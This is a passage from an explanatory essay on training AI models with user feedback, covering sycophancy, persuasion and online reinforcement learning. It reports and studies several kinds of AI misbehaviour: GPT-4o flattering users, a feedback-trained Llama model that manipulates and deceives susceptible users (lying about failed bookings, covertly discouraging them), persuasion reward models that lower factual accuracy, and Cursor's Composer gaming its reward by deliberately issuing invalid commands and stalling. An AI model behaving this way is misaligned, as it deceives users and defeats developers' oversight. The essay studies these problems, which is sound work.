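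An invented calculation shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to call her sister selfish. The main reward scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the ratings reward scores the flattering reply 0.3 points higher. If the ratings reward has weight w, the honest reply leads by

0.2 − 0.3w

The honest reply still wins by 0.05 when w is 0.5. Suppose another change halves the influence of the main reward, from 0.2 to 0.1. The honest reply wins by 0.1 without the ratings, but with both changes it loses by 0.05, and training pushes the model towards flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately would have missed the problem, because the honest reply wins in both tests.

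Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than OpenAI about the cause. They report that the teams examining HH traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. This agrees with OpenAI's first account, in which the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings can't easily explain all of the sycophancy, however, because GG, the late March version that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI went back to it because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had also been getting strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

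If the ratings reward was new in April, it could not have caused the earlier sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. But OpenAI's first account lists thumbs ratings among the signals it generally uses to shape its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other form. The new reward most likely strengthened a tendency the model already had.

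The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't show that any particular kind of training was responsible, and HH was in general use for less than a week.

### Approval now, consequences later

If ChatGPT tells a woman that she was right to call her sister selfish, she may well give the reply a thumbs-up. She is unlikely to change her rating a week later, when her sister still isn't answering the phone. A reward built from ratings therefore reflects her approval without the later harm to the relationship. This favours taking the user's side in a quarrel, because the most welcome reply is often that the other person is to blame.

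The A/B test had the same weakness as the reward because OpenAI judged the new model partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also added to the training. A model that had learned to exploit those ratings would therefore also do well on the test. Return visits are a more independent measure, but people may return to a chatbot because it always takes their side. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the finding is a reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit.

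*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint by Myra Cheng of Stanford and her colleagues, includes a study of the gap between approval and benefit. Participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. The sycophantic reply raised ratings of quality by 0.63 points, from a baseline of about 4.9, and the intention to use the AI again by 0.82 points, from about 4.2. It lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points, from about 5.1. The less useful reply would therefore have scored higher on approval and return visits, the two measures on which HH had done well.

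The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one kind of AI or the other, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026). People again became less inclined to apologise or take responsibility. The participants may have been in the wrong in these conflicts, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where someone ought to stand firm. It also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

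Making the chatbot sound less gushing would probably not help much. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, says in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) that a more neutral delivery made no difference when the content stayed the same. People were responding to what the AI told them about their actions.

### How users rated conversations they might regret

Anthropic has looked for the same gap in real ratings of its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message the user sends to a partner. Such conversations were rare overall but made up about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

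The researchers used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it concerned their beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

Ratings fell below average when the text suggested that a user had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some people had sent relatives or partners messages that Claude drafted, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me". The lower ratings look like a delayed signal correcting an early one, but the comparison is partly circular, because the classifier found many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. The favourable ratings in the first comparison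 don't have this problem, but they come only from people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them, who still rated their conversations above average. After the HH episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the woman whose message made things worse, because she finds out that it did, but it would not help someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that her sister is plotting against her, since she may stay grateful for years.

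Sharma and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary reward model would reduce such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as those picked without the reward model. A standard reward may therefore do nothing to offset a bias in users' ratings, though OpenAI believed that its own main reward signal had offset such a bias.

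### Manipulating the susceptible few

Before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had tested what training on user feedback could lead to. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, following the researchers' instructions.

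The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single conversations marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs ratings better than methods that need pairs of replies. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. They repeated this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
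|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking help | Apparent success, when the booking system had failed | To lie about the booking, or discourage the user from making one |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the dangers, so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

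The model had already had safety training and rarely behaved this way at the start. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy talk. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in users who preferred sound advice. Each user came with a note about their history and character, like one a chatbot's memory might contain. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the smallest share reported, the model learned to pick them out and treated the rest normally. In one example, a chef called Mateo admits to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the note describes him as independent, the model praises him for facing the problem and offers to help him find its causes. When the note describes him as gullible, the model tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should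 be more submissive.

A company would have trouble noticing a model that mistreats only a few users. If it mistreats 2% of them, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations will find one bad case on average, and the ratings will look excellent because the mistreated users are pleased. The model from the 2% experiment scored about the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. OpenAI discovered HH's flattery within a weekend because HH flattered nearly everyone, including people who found it ridiculous. A model that flattered only receptive users would have drawn far fewer complaints.

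Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely declined. But the model scored better on the public tests, so the remedy made it look safer than it was.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best, and in the booking setting the filtering led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, when a user who wanted a film festival pass mentioned a worry about subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter missed this reply because it resembles ordinary advice.

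The study shows what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how many people give them. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it. For comparison, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in 2025, and experts told the Times that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, but neither figure measures susceptibility to flattery. The notes also made the susceptible users easy to recognise. With subtler clues, the model sometimes had slightly more trouble identifying them.

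Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This is another argument for Meta's decision to rely on annotators. An assistant with memory has much more information about its user. OpenAI says memory made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

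### A wrong lesson or a wrong target

These results allow two readings. One is that live feedback trains a model to praise people because they approve of it, which is hardly a social skill, and that more conversations would only strengthen this tendency. The other is that the model does learn how to influence people, but the reward directs that ability at getting a thumbs-up instead of at helping them.

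HH fits the first reading better. A socially skilled flatterer would have noticed that the question about the cereal cafe was a joke. HH seems to have learned something true about the average user and applied it to everyone. Meta AI's misplaced goodbyes were a similar mistake.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues support the second. Their model adapted to each user, left out inconvenient facts and steered users away from requests it could not fulfil, as a human manipulator does. But the researchers trained it on language models they had instructed to have particular weaknesses, which are surely easier to detect than those of real users.

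Training on approval probably does teach a model to influence people to some extent, at least in how they feel about a conversation. If so, the same logs could be useful with a different reward. Some of the millions of replies that users liked must have told them something unwelcome. A model that learned from those could learn to tell a woman that she owes her sister an apology without making her close the app. But the developer would need a reliable way to recognise honest replies, and the booking experiment shows how easily a filter can miss dishonest ones.

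### What OpenAI changed

Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix, and that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies train their models. OpenAI first changed its release process, promising to add sycophancy tests, consider an early trial with volunteers, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI changed the training with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored replies for sycophancy on conversations like those of real users and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

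These reductions are large, but OpenAI measured them itself, and a model trained against a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects. The baseline was also that summer's GPT-4o, not HH. In October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that another update had cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, again by its own measurement.

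Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had added the missing tests, but it still had a commercial reason to prefer a chatbot that people use every day.

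There is little independent evidence from 2026. A study by Cheng and her colleagues, published in *Science* in March, tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models still endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. We can't tell from this average over all eleven models how much GPT-5 had improved. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist ran five informal tests of a more recent ChatGPT and found little open flattery, though its answers leaned slightly towards whichever opinion she had just expressed.

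Other companies' models can be sycophantic too. In May 2026 Willison quoted an Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships. OpenAI now relies partly on simulation to find such failures before release. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists mental health tests in which simulated users try to get bad replies from the model over the course of a conversation.

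## Training on measured outcomes: ad clicks and changed opinions

OpenAI rewarded its model for replies that users liked, without knowing what those replies led to. In advertising and political persuasion, developers can measure something much closer to the effect they want, by counting clicks on an ad or asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Meta has trained a model on ad clicks, and a team from several universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute has trained one on changed opinions.

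### From ad clicks to a reward

Facebook advertisers can use a Meta tool called Text Generation, which suggests variations on their ad text. They can edit or ignore the suggestions, or run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was a small Llama model trained to imitate rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to raise the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

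The training data came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same ad and let Meta test them. The picture, title and intended audience stayed the same. Suppose a bookshop tests two texts and each gets 2,000 views. If 70 people click on the first and 60 on the second, the rates are 3.5% and 3.0%, and the first text becomes the preferred one in a training pair. Jiang and colleagues built about 7 million such pairs and trained a reward model on them with the usual preference formula. They also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

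The ads being compared differ only in their text, so this reward model can't score well just by recognising the type of ad. Meta's love-reaction model had that weakness, since it could score well by recognising the kind of chat. The comparison still isn't a proper A/B test, because Meta's system searches for the best text while the ad is running and may show the texts to somewhat different people.

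The pairs are also noisy. Jiang and colleagues kept only texts with at least 2,000 views. If two texts with that many views have true click-through rates of 3.3% and 3.0%, the standard error of the difference between their observed rates is

√(0.033 × 0.967 / 2,000 + 0.030 × 0.970 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0055

or 0.55 percentage points, nearly twice the true difference. The better text would come out ahead only about 70% of the time. Many texts had more views than this, but noise may help to explain why the reward model picked the right text in only about 57% of new pairs, when guessing would get 50%.

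During the reinforcement learning that followed, the ad-writing model tended to write longer and longer ads, so the team added a length penalty to the usual penalty for straying from the original model. After enough training, the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The model could still exploit the reward model's errors, even though clicks may be a better target than hearts. The team therefore stopped training early, using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data to decide when.

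### Ten weeks on Facebook

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjusting for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate and other characteristics, Jiang and colleagues found that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%.

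The p-value was 0.03, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the adjusted lift from about 0.7% to 13%. Without the adjustment, the click-through rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a lift of 13%. AdLlama probably raised click-through rates, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues randomised and analysed the test by advertiser, which makes this interval more trustworthy than those from the love-reaction trial.

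The lift covers all the ads that an advertiser created during the test to prompt an immediate response, including those with text written by a person, so the effect on the AI-written ads alone could be larger. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. But the extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the wider choice rather than better writing.

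Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. If 3% of viewers click on an ad and 2% of those buy something, 2,000 views produce about one purchase, far too few to compare two texts. But an ad that exaggerates a discount might get more clicks and fewer sales. The researchers describe the lift as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they mainly measured clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, not sales.

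AdLlama learned only from ads that people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, which would let it try styles that no advertiser had used. They did not do this, so the 6.7% gain came from a single round.

### Measuring a changed opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test so far of Barnes's prediction that persuasion would suit machine learning. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so this was not a deployment.

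Each participant first rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for a position the researchers had chosen, in a text conversation of two to ten exchanges, and the participant rated the statements again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusting for initial ratings. If the group that talked to the model ended at 58 on average and the control group at 50, the effect was eight points.

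Measured opinion change is a much better label than a thumbs-up because participants answered questions about the issue rather than the chatbot, so a model could not score well just by being likeable. The control group also showed how much opinions would have changed anyway.

The first experiment produced 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o whose outcomes were known. The researchers used them to train another copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one to send. Chai had used the same method, called best-of-N.

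The researchers also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows how many points each method added to the average change in opinion.

| Method | Models | Added persuasion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Llama 3.1, small and large versions | +0.26 | 0.23 |
| Reward model | Llama 3.1, small and large versions | +2.32 | below 0.001 |
| Reward model | Commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 | 0.86 |
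| Reward model | Commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 | below 0.001 |

The Llama models changed opinions by 7.3 points without the reward model, so the 2.32-point gain is an improvement of nearly a third. The small version, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

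For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the average gain across the two experiments was only 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which left the reward model less variation to select from. A developer that already has a strong model may gain little from this method, although training the model's weights against the reward could help more.

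Imitation may have failed because a conversation can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. For example, some participants are easily persuaded, so copying the replies they received teaches a model little. The reward model instead had to choose between replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

### Facts, errors and personal details

In the version of the paper published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that models persuade mainly by supplying information. Of the eight strategies they tested, telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a method that begins by drawing out the listener's views. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

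With the reward model, the Llama models made an average of 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies rather than replies. But it suggests that the reward model also learned something about which arguments to choose or how to put them, which is closer to a social skill than reciting facts.

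Using the reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims made by the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.9 points but didn't make the models more persuasive. An AI system rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o had a much larger effect. The late March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Judging by the dates, the March version was probably the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its sycophantic update. OpenAI has not explained which part of the training made it more persuasive, so we can't credit the result to users' feedback.

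In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, because a Llama model told to make up information made more of them without becoming more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing inaccuracy as a by-product of whatever makes models persuasive. But the reward depended only on the participant's opinion afterwards, so it did not penalise false claims.

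Personalisation helped surprisingly little, adding 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some cases also details such as age, education and political party. Williams and colleagues' model did exploit such details, but its users were simulated. The effect may be small because arguments about national policy work in much the same way on most people. Advice about a quarrel between two sisters surely depends more on who they are, so personalisation may help more there.

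### Eleven minutes of messages

The 56,283 well-labelled conversations were enough to make a small model much more persuasive and commercial models slightly more so. Fewer might have worked too, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much well-labelled data a measurable gain requires.

If those conversations were as long as the average in the experiments, about seven exchanges, participants sent

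56,283 × 7 ≈ 394,000 messages

ChatGPT's users sent that many plainly social messages about every 11 minutes in mid-2025, by the earlier estimate of 50 million a day. However, the operator lacks data on their outcomes.

If users report how something turned out in one such message in 10,000, as assumed earlier, the operator would match the experiment's total in 11 days. These labels would be worse than the experiment's, partly because the operator would have no measurement from before the conversation. The operator could instead survey a random sample of users before and after their conversations. If 5% responded, it would need to invite about 1.1 million people to reach the same total, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's current weekly users.

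An AI company could also pay for the data. A later study by some of the same researchers paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 56,283 conversations averaging nine minutes would cost about £100,000, plus pay for time spent on questionnaires. Any large AI company can afford this. For outcomes that appear within minutes, having a billion users is therefore less of an advantage than the argument from mass deployment implies. Those users would mainly be valuable for situations that researchers can't stage, such as a real quarrel with a sister, where the outcome usually comes later.

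The amount of training data needed depends heavily on the kind of outcome measured. AdLlama was trained on about 5.5 million ad texts with at least 2,000 views each, or at least 11 billion views in total. Most views provided very little information, because only about one in 30 led to a click and the texts being compared had similar click rates. A survey participant provided far more, by giving a rating on a 100-point scale both before and after the conversation.

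### How much practice explains

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well commercial models and skilled people persuade, using a similar before-and-after measure of opinion on ten British policy issues. The researchers gave the models instructions but no special training in persuasion, whereas some of the people had a great deal of practice.

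| Persuaders | Relevant experience | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None required | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | About nine years of competition | 8.3 points |
| AI models | No training specifically for persuasion | About 13 points |

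The canvassers did no better than the tournament's top performers, despite having held hundreds of times as many relevant conversations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the tournament selected naturally persuasive people and the canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in a text chat. It is still some evidence against the idea that thousands of real conversations reliably produce an outstanding persuader.

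The researchers also gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point. In effect, they received the same kind of labelled data as a reward model, though only for about 20 conversations each. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching might have helped a little, but not enough for them to match the AI.

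Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

These results show that AI can outdo experts at a social task without any training aimed at that task. They are evidence against the claim that AI will stay weak in social domains, but they give little support to the claim that live conversations will provide the missing skill. The models may have relied mostly on knowledge from pre-training and on their ability to write quickly. Their developers may also have trained them on users' feedback, but the experiment can't show how much that contributed.

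Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld nearly all of the transcripts, partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with outcomes could help someone train a persuasive model. The study has 18,978 conversations, about a third as many as the reward model was trained on.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer on a questionnaire is less useful to a campaign than getting them to act. In the last experiment of the expert study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p.

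Persuasive AI can thus affect what people do, at least when it costs them less than a pound. But a model that is better at changing opinions isn't necessarily better at changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using real petitions that participants signed with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

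The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Both figures are imprecise. With only 15 combinations, the first is consistent with a true correlation of 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

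Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies gained 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did.

A reward model trained on changed opinions will favour replies that win over sceptics. A campaign that wants signatures needs replies that get sympathisers to act, which such a model may not favour. In that case, changed opinions would be a poor proxy, or surrogate outcome, for signatures. None of these studies trained a model on signatures or donations. A developer could do so with the methods used for opinions, but each participant would supply only a yes or no, or a sum of up to £1, and the model might again learn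 to make false claims to get results.

Some of the effects also faded quickly. In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. When researchers contacted the expert study's participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The persuasion reward model learned from opinions people gave within minutes of a conversation. To train one on lasting changes, a developer would have to wait months for each batch of labels.

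## How quickly live experience reaches the model

A company may learn within seconds that an ad got a click or that a reply annoyed someone, but this information only helps once it changes what the model writes. How soon that happens, and for which users, depends on where the company stores the information.

### Notes, retraining and continual updates

Suppose a woman tells her assistant that the apology it drafted made things worse, because her sister hates serious conversations by text. The quickest way to keep this information is to save a note, "call her sister, don't text", in a database and add it to the model's input in her next chat. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The note doesn't help other users because it is added only to her chats.

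Models also make poor use of such records. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave them series of related problems in six fields. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels and scores higher the fewer queries it needs, so it should improve as it works out what the labels mean. Halfway through, many of the labels change. The researchers measured learning as

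gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The gain is the share of the missing points that a model picks up when it has its history, so a model that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it gains 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input, gained 25.4% on average. The same model with a notepad it maintained itself gained 18.2%. Models often kept to a wrong early conclusion after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The task closest to social skill was a strategy game against opponents with hidden habits.

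With periodic retraining, the woman's report can't help another user until the next version is released, and even Meta's character team needed three to six weeks per version. Her report would also make almost no difference unless many other users had reported something similar.

With continual updates, the company changes the weights while the model is in use. Her experience could reach the stranger within hours if everyone shares one set of weights, but it stays with her, as a note would, if she has her own set. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is writing more than 2,400 replies at once with the same weights, so a full personal set might make each reply over 100 times as expensive. A large firm could generate enough traffic to justify its own set. A cheaper option for individuals is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of extra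 weights on top of a shared model.

### Why new training erases old skills

Changing the weights can also destroy abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has just two weights, a and b, and writes good job applications when a + b = 2 and good messages to relatives when a = 2. Both weights start at 1, so its applications are good. Training only on messages to relatives raises a to 2 and leaves b at 1, because b has no effect on those messages. The sum is now 3, so the applications are bad, even though a = 2 and b = 0 would have worked for both tasks.

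IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which in this model would push b down to 0. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for old skills, and might stop a at 1.5, leaving both skills mediocre. Developers can also add capacity, such as a third weight, c, that affects only family messages. If those messages are good when a + c = 2, training can set c to 1 without changing a or b. LoRA works similarly, but Transformer reports that it works poorly for large changes in skill.

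Replay is the most dependable of these in the two-weight model, but a company that uses it has to keep old data and train on it again with each update. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. Such forgetting may be why Meta's characters did so much worse at mathematics than the Llama model they came from.

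### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, shows how fast a company can update shared weights. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept.

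In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

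Training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward, J, fastest:

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π]

R is the reward for one suggestion, π is the probability the model gave it, and E is an average over suggestions from the current model. After one update, all the data come from an older model, so the formula no longer strictly applies. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh data before the next update. Releasing the model and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

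The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions is then

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

times what it was before. Programmers accept about as many suggestions as they used to and get fewer unwanted ones, so the model seems mainly to have learned when to keep quiet.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and checks the new version for lost abilities before releasing it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's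 code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many updates produced these modest gains.

Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and corrected the reward. Meta AI, by contrast, had learned from love reactions to ask too few questions.

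Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will notice when the model cheats. This is plausible for programming, where users soon notice missing code. It is less reassuring about flattery, because many people enjoy being flattered.

### Why code gives a better signal than advice

Cursor's Tab can learn from a programmer's response to every suggestion it displays, and that response usually comes within moments. Meta AI, by contrast, received a heart on only about one message in a thousand. A programmer who accepts code has to use it, so if it doesn't run, she will probably delete it the same day, which Cursor can see. Acceptance is still only a proxy for working code, because a bug may stay hidden for months.

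By contrast, the company may never find out how the sister took an apology. If it found out two weeks later, a model updated every five hours would have been updated 67 times by then, and the outcome would be off-policy data about a version that nobody uses any more.

Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of an edit. As the model takes on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. Feedback on social tasks could change in a similar way if an assistant handled a whole negotiation and received the outcome as feedback.

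### A robot in a shopping mall

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tried fast updating on a social task. They put a 28-centimetre robot called Sota in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors. Its replies came from a language model whose weights never changed. The robot learned only which of six speech settings to use. Each setting combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

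The robot chose its settings by Thompson sampling, which balances trying different options against using those that have worked so far. For each setting, the robot kept a count of successes, s, and failures, f. At the start of each encounter, it drew a random number for each setting from a bell-like curve centred near s / (s + f), and used the setting with the highest number. The curve is wide when a setting has had few trials, so the robot still occasionally used settings it had rarely tried. It updated the counts after every encounter, so one visitor's reaction could affect how it spoke to the next.

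The researchers compared three definitions of success, with about 480 encounters for each. The first was a rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet, the second was a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and the third was a conversation with at least two turns. Researchers judged the last two by watching on camera and voting. The table shows how often each setting succeeded and how many times the robot used it.

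| Speech setting | High rating | Thanks or goodbye | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% of 44 | 33% of 96 | 60% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 49% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63% of 98 | 39% of 148 | 56% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 61% of 240 | 36% of 105 | 50% of 18 |
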